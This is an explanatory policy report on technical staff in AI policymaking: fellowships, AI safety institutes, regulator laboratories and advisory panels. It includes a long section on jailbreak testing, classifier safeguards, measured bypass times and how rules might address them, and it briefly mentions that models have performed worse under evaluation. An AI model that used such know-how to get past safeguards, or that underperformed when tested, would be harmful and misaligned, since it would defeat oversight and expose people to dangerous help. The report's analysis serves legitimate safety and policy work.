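# Technical staff in AI policymaking: fellowships, safety institutes, regulator laboratories and advisory panels

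## Four ways to bring technical staff into AI policymaking

Technical staff in AI policymaking are people who can build, test or attack AI systems and who use that skill for a government. Most officials who write and apply laws are lawyers, economists or generalists, and few of them could test a model or say what a test result means for the wording of a rule. Governments bring in people who can mainly through fellowships, AI safety institutes, laboratories inside regulators, and advisory panels. These four routes differ in what they let technical staff see, and even more in what happens to their findings.

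### What developers know and officials do not

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how it performed on internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. Training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an outside scientist cannot simply build another one and check.

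Voluntary disclosure has not closed the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 index used different questions and added companies, but scores fell for most developers included in both years, by 37 points for Mistral and 29 for Meta. Companies tended to publish the results of risk tests but often left out the detail an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

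Even full disclosure would help only readers who can use it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws on the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who distinguish the expertise needed to talk credibly with specialists from the expertise needed to do their work. The paper argues that AI regulators rely on the first kind, which becomes inadequate as systems grow more capable. Oliver Ilott, who directed the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, said the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

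The best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, call this the pacing problem and want rules specific to the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues instead that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, partly because of regulatory capture, the tendency of an industry to end up steering its own regulator. This dispute over how many new rules to write does not settle whether the state needs technical staff, since even an agency that applies an old law on deceptive selling to a chatbot must find out what the chatbot did.

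### The four designs

| Design | Who employs the person | How long they stay | What they can see | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Often an outside sponsor | A fixed term, commonly a year | What the host office sees | Nothing; they advise the legislator or official |
| AI safety institute | Usually the state | As long as post and budget last | Models that developers agree to share, sometimes before release | What to test and, within the access agreement, what to publish |
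| Regulator laboratory | The regulator | As long as post and budget last | Whatever the regulator can legally demand | Technical questions; the regulator's heads order or fine |
| Advisory panel | Usually a university, company or nonprofit | Part-time, for a set term or a single task | What the host body shows them | Nothing; they recommend |

A fellowship places a technical person in a legislator's office or an agency. According to the House Ethics Committee, an office in the US House of Representatives may use a mid-career fellow whose employer keeps paying their salary, and an organization with no tie to the office should run the program. Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, but the committee recommends that offices hold them to House rules. To limit conflicts of interest, ethics rules keep fellows off work that touches their sponsor's interests. Fellows get to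 work close to the drafting of bills, but the job gives them no special access to AI models.

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) bases this type on the bodies that the UK, the US and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024, which were governmental and technical, focused on the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. Lacking these powers keeps an institute small, quick and out of some political fights, but it also makes the institute rely on access that developers grant by voluntary agreement and can withdraw. Araujo and colleagues think companies cooperate partly because they fear stronger enforcement if they refuse. They also report the criticism that such a close relationship may make an institute lose its impartiality.

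A regulator laboratory sits inside a body that can investigate, order or fine. Its staff work on cases, unlike the technologists who build government websites, a distinction drawn in *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for state regulators by four former chief technologists of US agencies, explains how they do this work. The tasks in Georgetown Law's *Working with Technologists* template (2025) cover an investigation from start to finish. A technologist helps to draft the subpoena so that it covers the right logs, source code and models, looks for gaps in what the company hands over, tests the product, and vets the terms of a settlement. On a Lawfare podcast about the guide, one speaker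 recalled that enforcement offices with an in-house technologist adopted the saying "sampling is for ice cream" because they had learned to ask for all of the data.

Advisory panels bring in outside experts who keep their own jobs. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the U.S. Congress until 1995, had a council that shows the usual terms. Its ten public members served four-year terms, were paid by the day and reviewed the office's work when its board asked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The panel advising on the safety report by Bengio and colleagues had an even narrower brief. Its members, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, gave "technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy.

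Some bodies combine these types. The EU's AI Office both tests models and enforces a law, and many members of Japan's institute work there part-time while keeping their jobs in industry.

Private evaluators are another route, but they fall outside the four designs because their testers do not work for the state. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast-growing market in which AI companies largely set the terms, including what gets tested, who pays and what the public hears. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that an assessor who wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. A safety institute that relies on voluntary access faces a milder form of the same pressure, with a government's authority behind it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier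 AI* (2026) raises the possibility of exit clauses that let a developer leave an evaluation before the findings come out. Some US states have begun to legislate. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California created an official designation for evaluators in September 2026 but did not require developers to hire one.

### From a test result to an enforceable rule

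Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop it from giving harmful help. The tester then has only a record of how one version of the model answered one prompt. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should count only for the version and setting that the evaluators examined, and that a new version needs a new evaluation.

Usually, the tester next tells the company privately, and the company retrains the model or adds a filter. This is often the quickest protection anyone gets, but it creates no duty, so the company may drop the fix from a later model and its competitors may never hear of the flaw.

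An agency can share the lesson with every developer by publishing guidance. The guidance describes the weakness in general terms and recommends a practice, which developers are free to ignore. A binding rule makes the practice a legal duty, but a legislature has to pass it or a regulator has to issue it under existing powers. The last step is enforcement, in which somebody checks whether a company complied and, if it did not, orders a change or imposes a fine.

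Many findings go no further than a private fix. A few can skip steps, as when a regulator with a general law against deception goes straight from a test to a case. Each of the four designs places people at a different point on this path. Institute staff produce test results and talk to companies. Fellows are available while a bill is being drafted, panels comment on guidance and proposed rules, and laboratory staff are most useful during enforcement. As a result, the person who saw the jailbreak succeed often has no part in drafting the clause, which may be written by someone who never saw the test.

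### What makes a rule workable

A workable rule names who must do what. This is hard for AI, where one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third offers that product to users. If a rule requires only that "safeguards must be adequate", each company can claim that the duty belongs to another. Much of a technologist's value to a regulator comes from replacing such phrases with specific requirements. Georgetown Law gives the example of "improve transparency", which means little in a settlement until someone turns it into concrete technical commitments.

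Someone must also be able to check whether the company complied. Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet give a robust, numerical assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behavior, and that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. An inspector can therefore verify that a company met a duty to run a stated test, keep the logs and report the result, but not that it met a duty to ensure its model never gives harmful help. A company might meet the testing duty in full and still release an unsafe model.

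The rule also has to work against new attacks. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, so a rule that lists forbidden prompts would be out of date almost at once. Rules with numerical thresholds can also become outdated. Some current rules use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need stricter risk management. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which doesn't change the training figure.

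The more exactly a law specifies a duty, the easier it is to check compliance, but the sooner the duty becomes outdated. A broad duty of care lasts for decades, but lawyers can dispute what it requires for most of that time. One solution is to specify a procedure and leave its technical content open. For example, a law could require a developer to test against newly discovered attacks at set intervals and repair serious failures by a deadline. This only works if someone in government can judge which attacks are new and which failures are serious.

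Finally, the response must fit the severity of the harm. A jailbreak that yields a rude poem and one that yields instructions for a weapon can look alike as technical results. Kalkar and colleagues propose deciding which systems need outside checks based partly on how severe and how reversible the harm could be. They point out that the same model may draft emails or screen job applicants, and that only the second use is likely to call for an independent evaluation. A proportionate response is hard to choose when evidence is thin, because acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

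### Two earlier American experiments

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began its policy fellowships in 1973 with seven fellows in congressional offices, according to its *Program History*. The one-year placements later spread to federal agencies, and more than 4,000 people have now taken part. Today's AI fellowships follow much the same pattern.

Congress had created the Office of Technology Assessment a year earlier, in 1972, because members felt outmatched by the president's experts. The office produced about 750 reports and other papers and had a budget of $21.3 million in its last full year. The law barred it from running laboratories. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and some came too late for the votes they concerned. Conservative critics accused it of bias, especially over its doubts about President Reagan's missile shield. In 1995 a new Republican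 majority ended its funding, arguing mainly that other agencies did the same work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says instead that the majority wanted the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. John Gibbons, who had led the office for 14 years, said of its fall, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one", as quoted in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

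### Why influence is hard to trace

The Office of Technology Assessment worked largely in the open, but people still disagree about what it achieved. In 1979, a senator who oversaw its budget passed on colleagues' complaints that most of its studies gathered dust in a warehouse. The Foundation for American Innovation credits its warnings about a single program, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with saving at least $60 billion, an estimate that depends on a guess about what Congress would have spent without them. Just after the office closed, The Scientist wrote that its reports "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact.

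Other advice leaves much less evidence. *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group CSRL, points out that the Congressional Research Service does not have to show its answer to a member's question to anyone else. The watchdog group POGO complained that the House kept no records on its fellows. Safety institutes and private evaluators may have agreed with a developer to keep details confidential. A technical adviser's best work can be preventing a bad clause from ever being drafted, which leaves no record.

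A good clause, when one does appear, tends to have several sources. A fellow may have drafted it after an institute published a test and a panel recommended something similar, while a company was lobbying for nearly the same words. All of them can truthfully say they pushed for it. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan suggest judging institutes by whether their findings enter regulations and whether companies change their practices. These are sensible measures, but a match between a finding and a later rule does not show that the finding led to the rule. A dated trail is better evidence: a finding recorded before the first draft, a later change to the draft, and an account of that change from someone who gains nothing by crediting the adviser.

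## Why jailbreak findings are hard to write into rules

A jailbreak shows that someone got past a model's safeguards at least once. Before officials can base a rule on it, they need to know which safeguard failed, how many kinds of harmful request the method works for, how much work it took and how dangerous the answers were. Testers have begun to measure these things, but the results depend heavily on who attacks, what access they have and what kind of misuse they try.

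### How safeguards work

The most basic safeguard is trained refusal. Developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline and requests it should answer, and the model learns a boundary between them. That boundary is always an approximation, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. Better examples make it more accurate, but the model will still treat some harmful requests as permitted.

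Several leading developers therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that the AI company Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses very little computing power runs on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The larger classifier reads each answer alongside the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own.

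OpenAI uses a similar design. Its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower one that blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also suspend suspicious accounts, and it lets vetted security professionals do some work that it blocks for everyone else.

A narrow jailbreak works on one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range. Testers define the boundary differently. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a field. Their main test was stricter. An attack had to get answers to all eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An attack that got answers to only six would meet their definition but fail their test.

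### What testers have measured

The longest public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing on more than 30 systems. Testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked. In a test concerning biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one model. In the same kind of test on a model released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert time.

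Protection improved much less elsewhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some companies' recent models. Models with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were especially hard to protect, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove the refusal training and leave out the classifiers. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI concluded that the effort a company put into its defenses mattered most.

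A month later, Cunningham and colleagues published the best result so far for a defender. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. After 30 hours, they did find one serious flaw that got answers to more than five. If discoveries come at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours is still consistent with one for roughly every 580 hours of similar effort. Results also depend on who the attackers are. The same kind of program had found no universal jailbreak in an earlier version of the system, but experts outside the program found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

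In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final fix because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The earlier seven-hour result came from a test that covered a different type of misuse, so the shorter time does not show that defenses had weakened.

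OpenAI reported in GPT-5.6's system card that AISI tested the model in several rounds in the summer of 2026 and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Unlike a criminal, who would lack this access, the testers could read the monitoring system's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt.

Testers got very different results when they tried to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. SC Media reported that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts over some 1,000 hours but produced only two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and no universal one. Yet according to CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days.

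OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains the newest detailed figures. Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden help and left the model's skills intact. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that yielded help with developing cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. On a fixed set of biological jailbreak attempts rated high risk, Astra without its classifiers refused 97.3%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably exaggerates the improvement, because the attempts were designed to beat earlier models. To test whether the gains carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the set from an attacking system that was not used in Astra's training.

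### Two calculations with an invented filter

Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. These numbers are invented. The chance that the filter stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If attempts are independent, a filter that stops 99.9% of attacks has about a 10% chance of letting at least one through in 100 attempts, and a 63% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a blocked prompt may fail every time, whereas an attacker who learns from each failure does better than these figures suggest, and a developer that suspends the account after the fifth of 100 attempts prevents the other 95. Still, the percentage of attacks blocked means little without the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI accounts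 for this in one of its tests for Astra, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

The other calculation concerns false alarms. Suppose the same hypothetical filter screens 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones.

| | Requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Benign | 9,999,900 | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |
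| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,098 | 9,899,902 |

Only about one flagged request in 1,000 is harmful, so a law that required a company to report every flagged user to the police would overwhelm them with reports about innocent people. Real filters can flag far fewer benign requests. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would be 5,000 requests out of 10 million. But if 100 of the 10 million were harmful and the system caught them all, 98% of the flagged requests would still be benign.

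Developers can catch more attacks by blocking more legitimate work. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. SecureBio, an outside tester of Astra's biological safeguards, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. A rule that counts only successful attacks would push every developer to block more legitimate work, particularly that of biologists and security staff.

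### Four rules a legislature could write

The simplest rule would forbid the release of any model that someone can jailbreak. By December 2025, AISI had jailbroken every system whose safeguards it had attacked, so this rule would have outlawed them all and left the regulator to choose whom to prosecute. Developers could never prove compliance through testing, although an inspector could prove a breach by reproducing one jailbreak. Developers would also have a reason to stop looking for flaws, since any their staff found would be evidence against them.

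Developers could also dispute what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers, which keep working when someone gets past the model's own refusals. A ban would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or the whole product. If it covered only universal jailbreaks, people would still argue about how many questions out of eight an attack must get the model to answer. A definition written for a chatbot's answers may also not fit later models that carry out tasks in hundreds of steps.

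A legislature might instead require a model to withstand a minimum effort, say 40 hours of attack by experts. An inspector with skilled staff could run that test, and the requirement would reward spending on defenses. But the result would also depend on the testers, and a developer that chose its own could pick slow ones or deny them useful access. It could also strengthen defenses only in the subjects being tested, such as biology, or train the model on the attacks that examiners were known to use.

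Even an honest measurement would be imprecise. If discoveries come at random but at a steady average rate, a single success after seven hours is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average time to success of anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. This rule would also go out of date faster than the other three. An unchanged model could pass one day and fail the next because someone had published a working prompt or a better automated tool. AISI's 10-minute result shows how little time an expert needs once a weakness is public.

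A third option is to regulate the process of finding and fixing flaws. The law could require developers to test regularly, fix flaws by a deadline, accept reports from outsiders and let testers retry their attacks after a fix. Much of this already happens voluntarily. In May 2025, AISI began an ongoing effort to attack OpenAI's biological safeguards, which OpenAI says is not tied to any one model's launch. An inspector could check the dates, read the logs and test whether a reported jailbreak still works.

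The repairs may be too narrow, however. After its automated search found a strong jailbreak for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reduced that attack's success rate from 10% to zero. It also worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The rule should therefore require retests with variations on the original attack, on the version the public will use. AISI could not run such a retest for GPT-5.5. A developer might also label serious flaws minor to escape the deadline. The duty to repair assumes that the developer still controls the model, which is untrue once it has published the weights. A process rule otherwise ages fairly well because it names no particular attack, though its deadlines and severity grades would need revision.

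The last option makes the required protections depend on what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI has a voluntary version. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its refusals and monitoring, and limited access to its most advanced cyber skills. OpenAI wrote the threshold, applied it and judged whether the protections were enough, but a law could give at least one of those jobs to someone else.

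An inspector could verify that the required protections were running and repeat the capability tests. Repeating them matters because a developer that wanted a low score could easily get one by testing the model with poor instructions and tools. AISI raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points just by improving both.

Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less competent, as developers might also argue. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But under the strongest attack from OpenAI's automated search, GPT-5.6 scored 83.0% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% when OpenAI switched off blocking. A regulator would be safer assuming that a jailbroken model keeps its full ability.

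Capability thresholds also go out of date, because a skill that only one model has this year may be common the next. AISI expects strong safeguards on leading models mainly to give defenders an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available. Protections that made sense at the start of that period could later deny legitimate users help that attackers can get elsewhere.

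A workable law would probably use model capability to decide which developers have duties, and base most of those duties on a process for finding and fixing jailbreaks. The hours experts need to jailbreak a model would still be useful evidence of whether defenses were improving, as long as nobody treated them as a pass mark. There is little case for an outright ban on jailbreakable models while skilled testers keep finding ways past the defenses.

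### Publishing a finding that also helps attackers

Regulators usually publish the evidence for a rule, but a full record of a jailbreak would also show readers how to repeat it. Until its trends report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report gives the type of misuse and the time an expert needed, but it does not name the two models in its 40-fold comparison. AISI also keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret. A legislator can learn from the report that some companies protect their models much better than others, but cannot tell which companies those are.

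The standard practice in software security is for a researcher to tell the maker about a flaw privately, wait for a repair and then publish. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far that practice suits AI safeguards. It fits imperfectly, because a repair may stop one jailbreak and leave similar ones working, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

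AISI's February 2026 announcement of its automated technique shows the risks and benefits of publishing such research. CNAS credits the technique with "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", and criminals can read public research too. But if AISI had kept the technique secret, only the developers it chose to tell would have benefited. Publication let every company test its defenses against the method and gave governments a reason to doubt earlier claims of robustness.

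A government can publish the type of misuse, how much access the testers had, how long they took and whether the fix held, while keeping the working prompt private. CNAS proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and decide what to make public. Without staff who can carry out the attack, officials would have to take the word of the person who reported the jailbreak or the company whose model failed.

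## Technical fellowships in the US Congress and federal agencies

Three fellowship programs bring technical people into AI policymaking in Washington. TechCongress, a nonprofit, places technologists with members and committees of Congress. The AAAS fellowships cover all the sciences and added an AI cohort in 2023. The Horizon Fellowship, which began in 2022, covers AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, and places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. In each program, an outside organization pays the congressional fellow and the host office directs the fellow's work.

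### Selection, pay and daily work

TechCongress fellowships last 11 months for early-career fellows, who usually have two to six years of experience, and 13 months for mid-career fellows, who have at least eight. Applicants write two essays and a policy memo, and the first reviewers do not see their names. Two interviews follow, and the whole process takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. The selectors look for technical ability and skill at explaining technology to people outside the field. For 2026, TechCongress offered mid-career fellows $96,720 a year and early-career fellows $6,125 a month, according to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

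After three weeks of lessons on how Congress works, TechCongress fellows interview with offices and choose where to work. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counted 130 placements to date. The program hoped to recruit 20 people for 2026, and 16 arrived in January. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 of them with their offices and subjects. Nine of the 15 work on AI, often alongside semiconductors, energy or privacy, but none is listed as working on AI model testing. Representative Lori Trahan has co-written a draft law on frontier models, but the fellow in her office works on consumer protection and privacy.

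Fellows spend much of a typical week reading bills, following the news, meeting interest groups and advising the permanent staff. Some help organize hearings or write letters demanding information. Julie Lin, a hardware engineer who left Microsoft for a 2022 fellowship, told TechCongress that new arrivals got no plan for their first months and learned most things by word of mouth.

AAAS put its AI cohort together quickly. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had a panel interview on August 15, 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) lists six members of the cohort, including a Stanford academic and people who had worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta. Wagstaff spent a year with Senator Mark Kelly, analyzing AI bills,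 proposing new ones, training the office's staff to use AI and working on bills about NASA, commercial space and aviation. By Wagstaff's count, AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. The wider AAAS program continues, and the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) includes it among dozens of sponsored placements.

Horizon pays senior fellows more than TechCongress does. Salaries for its 2027 cohort are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 toward benefits (Opportunity Desk, 2026). Fellows train remotely and part-time for ten weeks, and Horizon then funds them for one or two years. Past hosts include the White House, the Department of Commerce, Senate committees and House offices, according to Rutgers University. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the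 program, said in a job advertisement that it had had more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 for 2026, its largest cohort. Horizon also accepts historians, lawyers and doctors and does not require a technical degree, so the number of fellows who could test an AI model is lower than these totals.

### A one-time fellowship on AI safety

In 2024 TechCongress announced a single 12-month AI Safety Fellowship in the executive branch, its first program outside Congress. The stipend was $190,000, about twice what its mid-career congressional fellows received in 2026. An independent board would choose from anonymized applications. Possible hosts included the departments of Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy.

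TechCongress presented the AI Safety Fellowship as a stopgap for agencies that needed people to design reliable tests for new AI models. A year with a fellow would show an agency whether such a post was worth paying for. TechCongress had taken this approach in 2020, when it placed fellows to help Congress work online, and the House later created a permanent digital service. It is unclear whether the AI Safety Fellowship led to any permanent posts, but it was better suited than a congressional placement to bringing test results into government because, unlike most senators' offices, an agency that evaluates models can give a fellow something to test.

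### Three bills that fellows worked on

A bill lists its sponsors but not the people who drafted it, so accounts of a fellow's contribution usually come from the fellow or the program. One of the more detailed accounts concerns the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have set rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. Allison Jia, who had studied computer science at Stanford, spent the summer of 2024 on a ten-week Stanford fellowship with the Senate committee that was finishing the bill.

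Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) describes how Jia's team consulted more than 100 companies, civil society groups and agencies. When Jia disagreed with a definition, she researched it and presented her evidence, and the team changed the text. Another Stanford fellow, Liana Keesing, had helped organize a hearing that contributed to the bill. The committee's counsel praised the fellows' hands-on expertise but did not credit them with any particular clause. Congress ended its session in January 2025 without passing the bill.

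Wagstaff describes giving Senator Kelly a list of ideas for AI legislation. Kelly set the priorities, and one idea became the Consumers LEARN AI Act. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write a national strategy on AI literacy and run a public campaign about what AI can and cannot do. To illustrate the need for it, Wagstaff cites lawyers who trusted court cases that a chatbot had invented. Kelly, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2024, and a House version followed in September. The sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education, but it has not become law.

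B Cavello, a 2021 TechCongress fellow, worked on algorithmic accountability for Senator Ron Wyden, who had introduced the first version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* that the 2022 version would have created a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC. Wyden introduced the bill again in 2023 and in June 2025. The latest version would require companies with more than $50 million in revenue to test automated systems that make important decisions, such as screening job applicants, for bias, privacy risks and accuracy. They would report the results to the FTC. LegisLetter's *S. 2164*, last updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee on the day Wyden introduced it.

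None of the three accounts mentions a finding about safeguards. Wyden's bill comes closest because it would require tests, but those tests would check for unfair or inaccurate decisions, not for ways to make a model give dangerous help. All three bills predate AISI's two-year record of jailbreak tests, published in December 2025, so the fellows had much less government testing to draw on than fellows do now.

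A few measures that did become law are closer to the subject. Wagstaff lists two from annual defense acts, a Pentagon program that rewards people for finding flaws in AI and a Defense Department team to assess AI models, but does not connect either to a fellow. In June 2026, a selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent.

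### Evidence on what fellows achieve

Most of the public evidence of what these fellowships achieve comes from the programs and their fellows. TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to organize the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified, and with "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labor in Xinjiang. Driving that law's enactment would be a substantial achievement, but the law has nothing to do with AI. TechCongress tells applicants that passing a bill during a fellowship is rare and that it judges success more by what fellows learn and where they go next.

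By that standard, the clearest result is that 35 of the 130 fellows placed (27%) had become congressional staff by the end of 2025. Some of them might have gone to work in Congress without the fellowship, and the figure does not show how long they stayed. Lin, the former Microsoft engineer, missed the measurements available in engineering and asked, "How do I know if I'm having impact?"

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, assessed Horizon in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, interviewing several current and former fellows and several people who work in US policy. Every fellow interviewed said the program had affected their decision to enter public service, and everyone who had finished it had stayed in policy work. Founders Pledge considered it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The assessment had no comparison group, relied on people with reasons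 to think well of the program, and did not examine whether any fellow's work had improved a law.

If about 90 offices want an AAAS fellow and only 36 get one, a researcher could compare the bills, hearing questions and amendments that offices with and without a fellow produce in the following year. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows prefer some offices to others, but it would provide better evidence than alumni interviews. The researcher could also ask technical readers to grade the bills without telling them which offices had fellows.

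### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

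Some critics objected to the ideas they expected the fellows to bring. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Others objected to the funder's business ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. A licensing law might protect those companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of POGO argued that fellows should not draft bills or brief legislators on subjects where their backers could gain.

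Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and argued that the rules in question would cost the largest AI companies most. It also said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Several congressional offices stressed that senior staff supervised their fellows and that legislators made the decisions. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

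Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document inviting candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document welcomed ideological diversity, and Horizon's later web page left out the invitation. The reporting showed that people from one funder's network had unusually good access to the senators writing AI bills, but not that any fellow had changed a clause to suit the funder. Stretton's rule would have been hard to apply, since an AI fellow whose backer cares about AI policy in general would have almost nothing left to work on.

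The commercial objection applied more directly to AAAS. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in December that technology companies were helping to pay for the AAAS AI cohort. The companies were Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, and AAAS said they provided about 35% of the program's funds, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Because the money is pooled, no fellow has a single corporate sponsor, but every fellow depends partly on companies that Congress may regulate.

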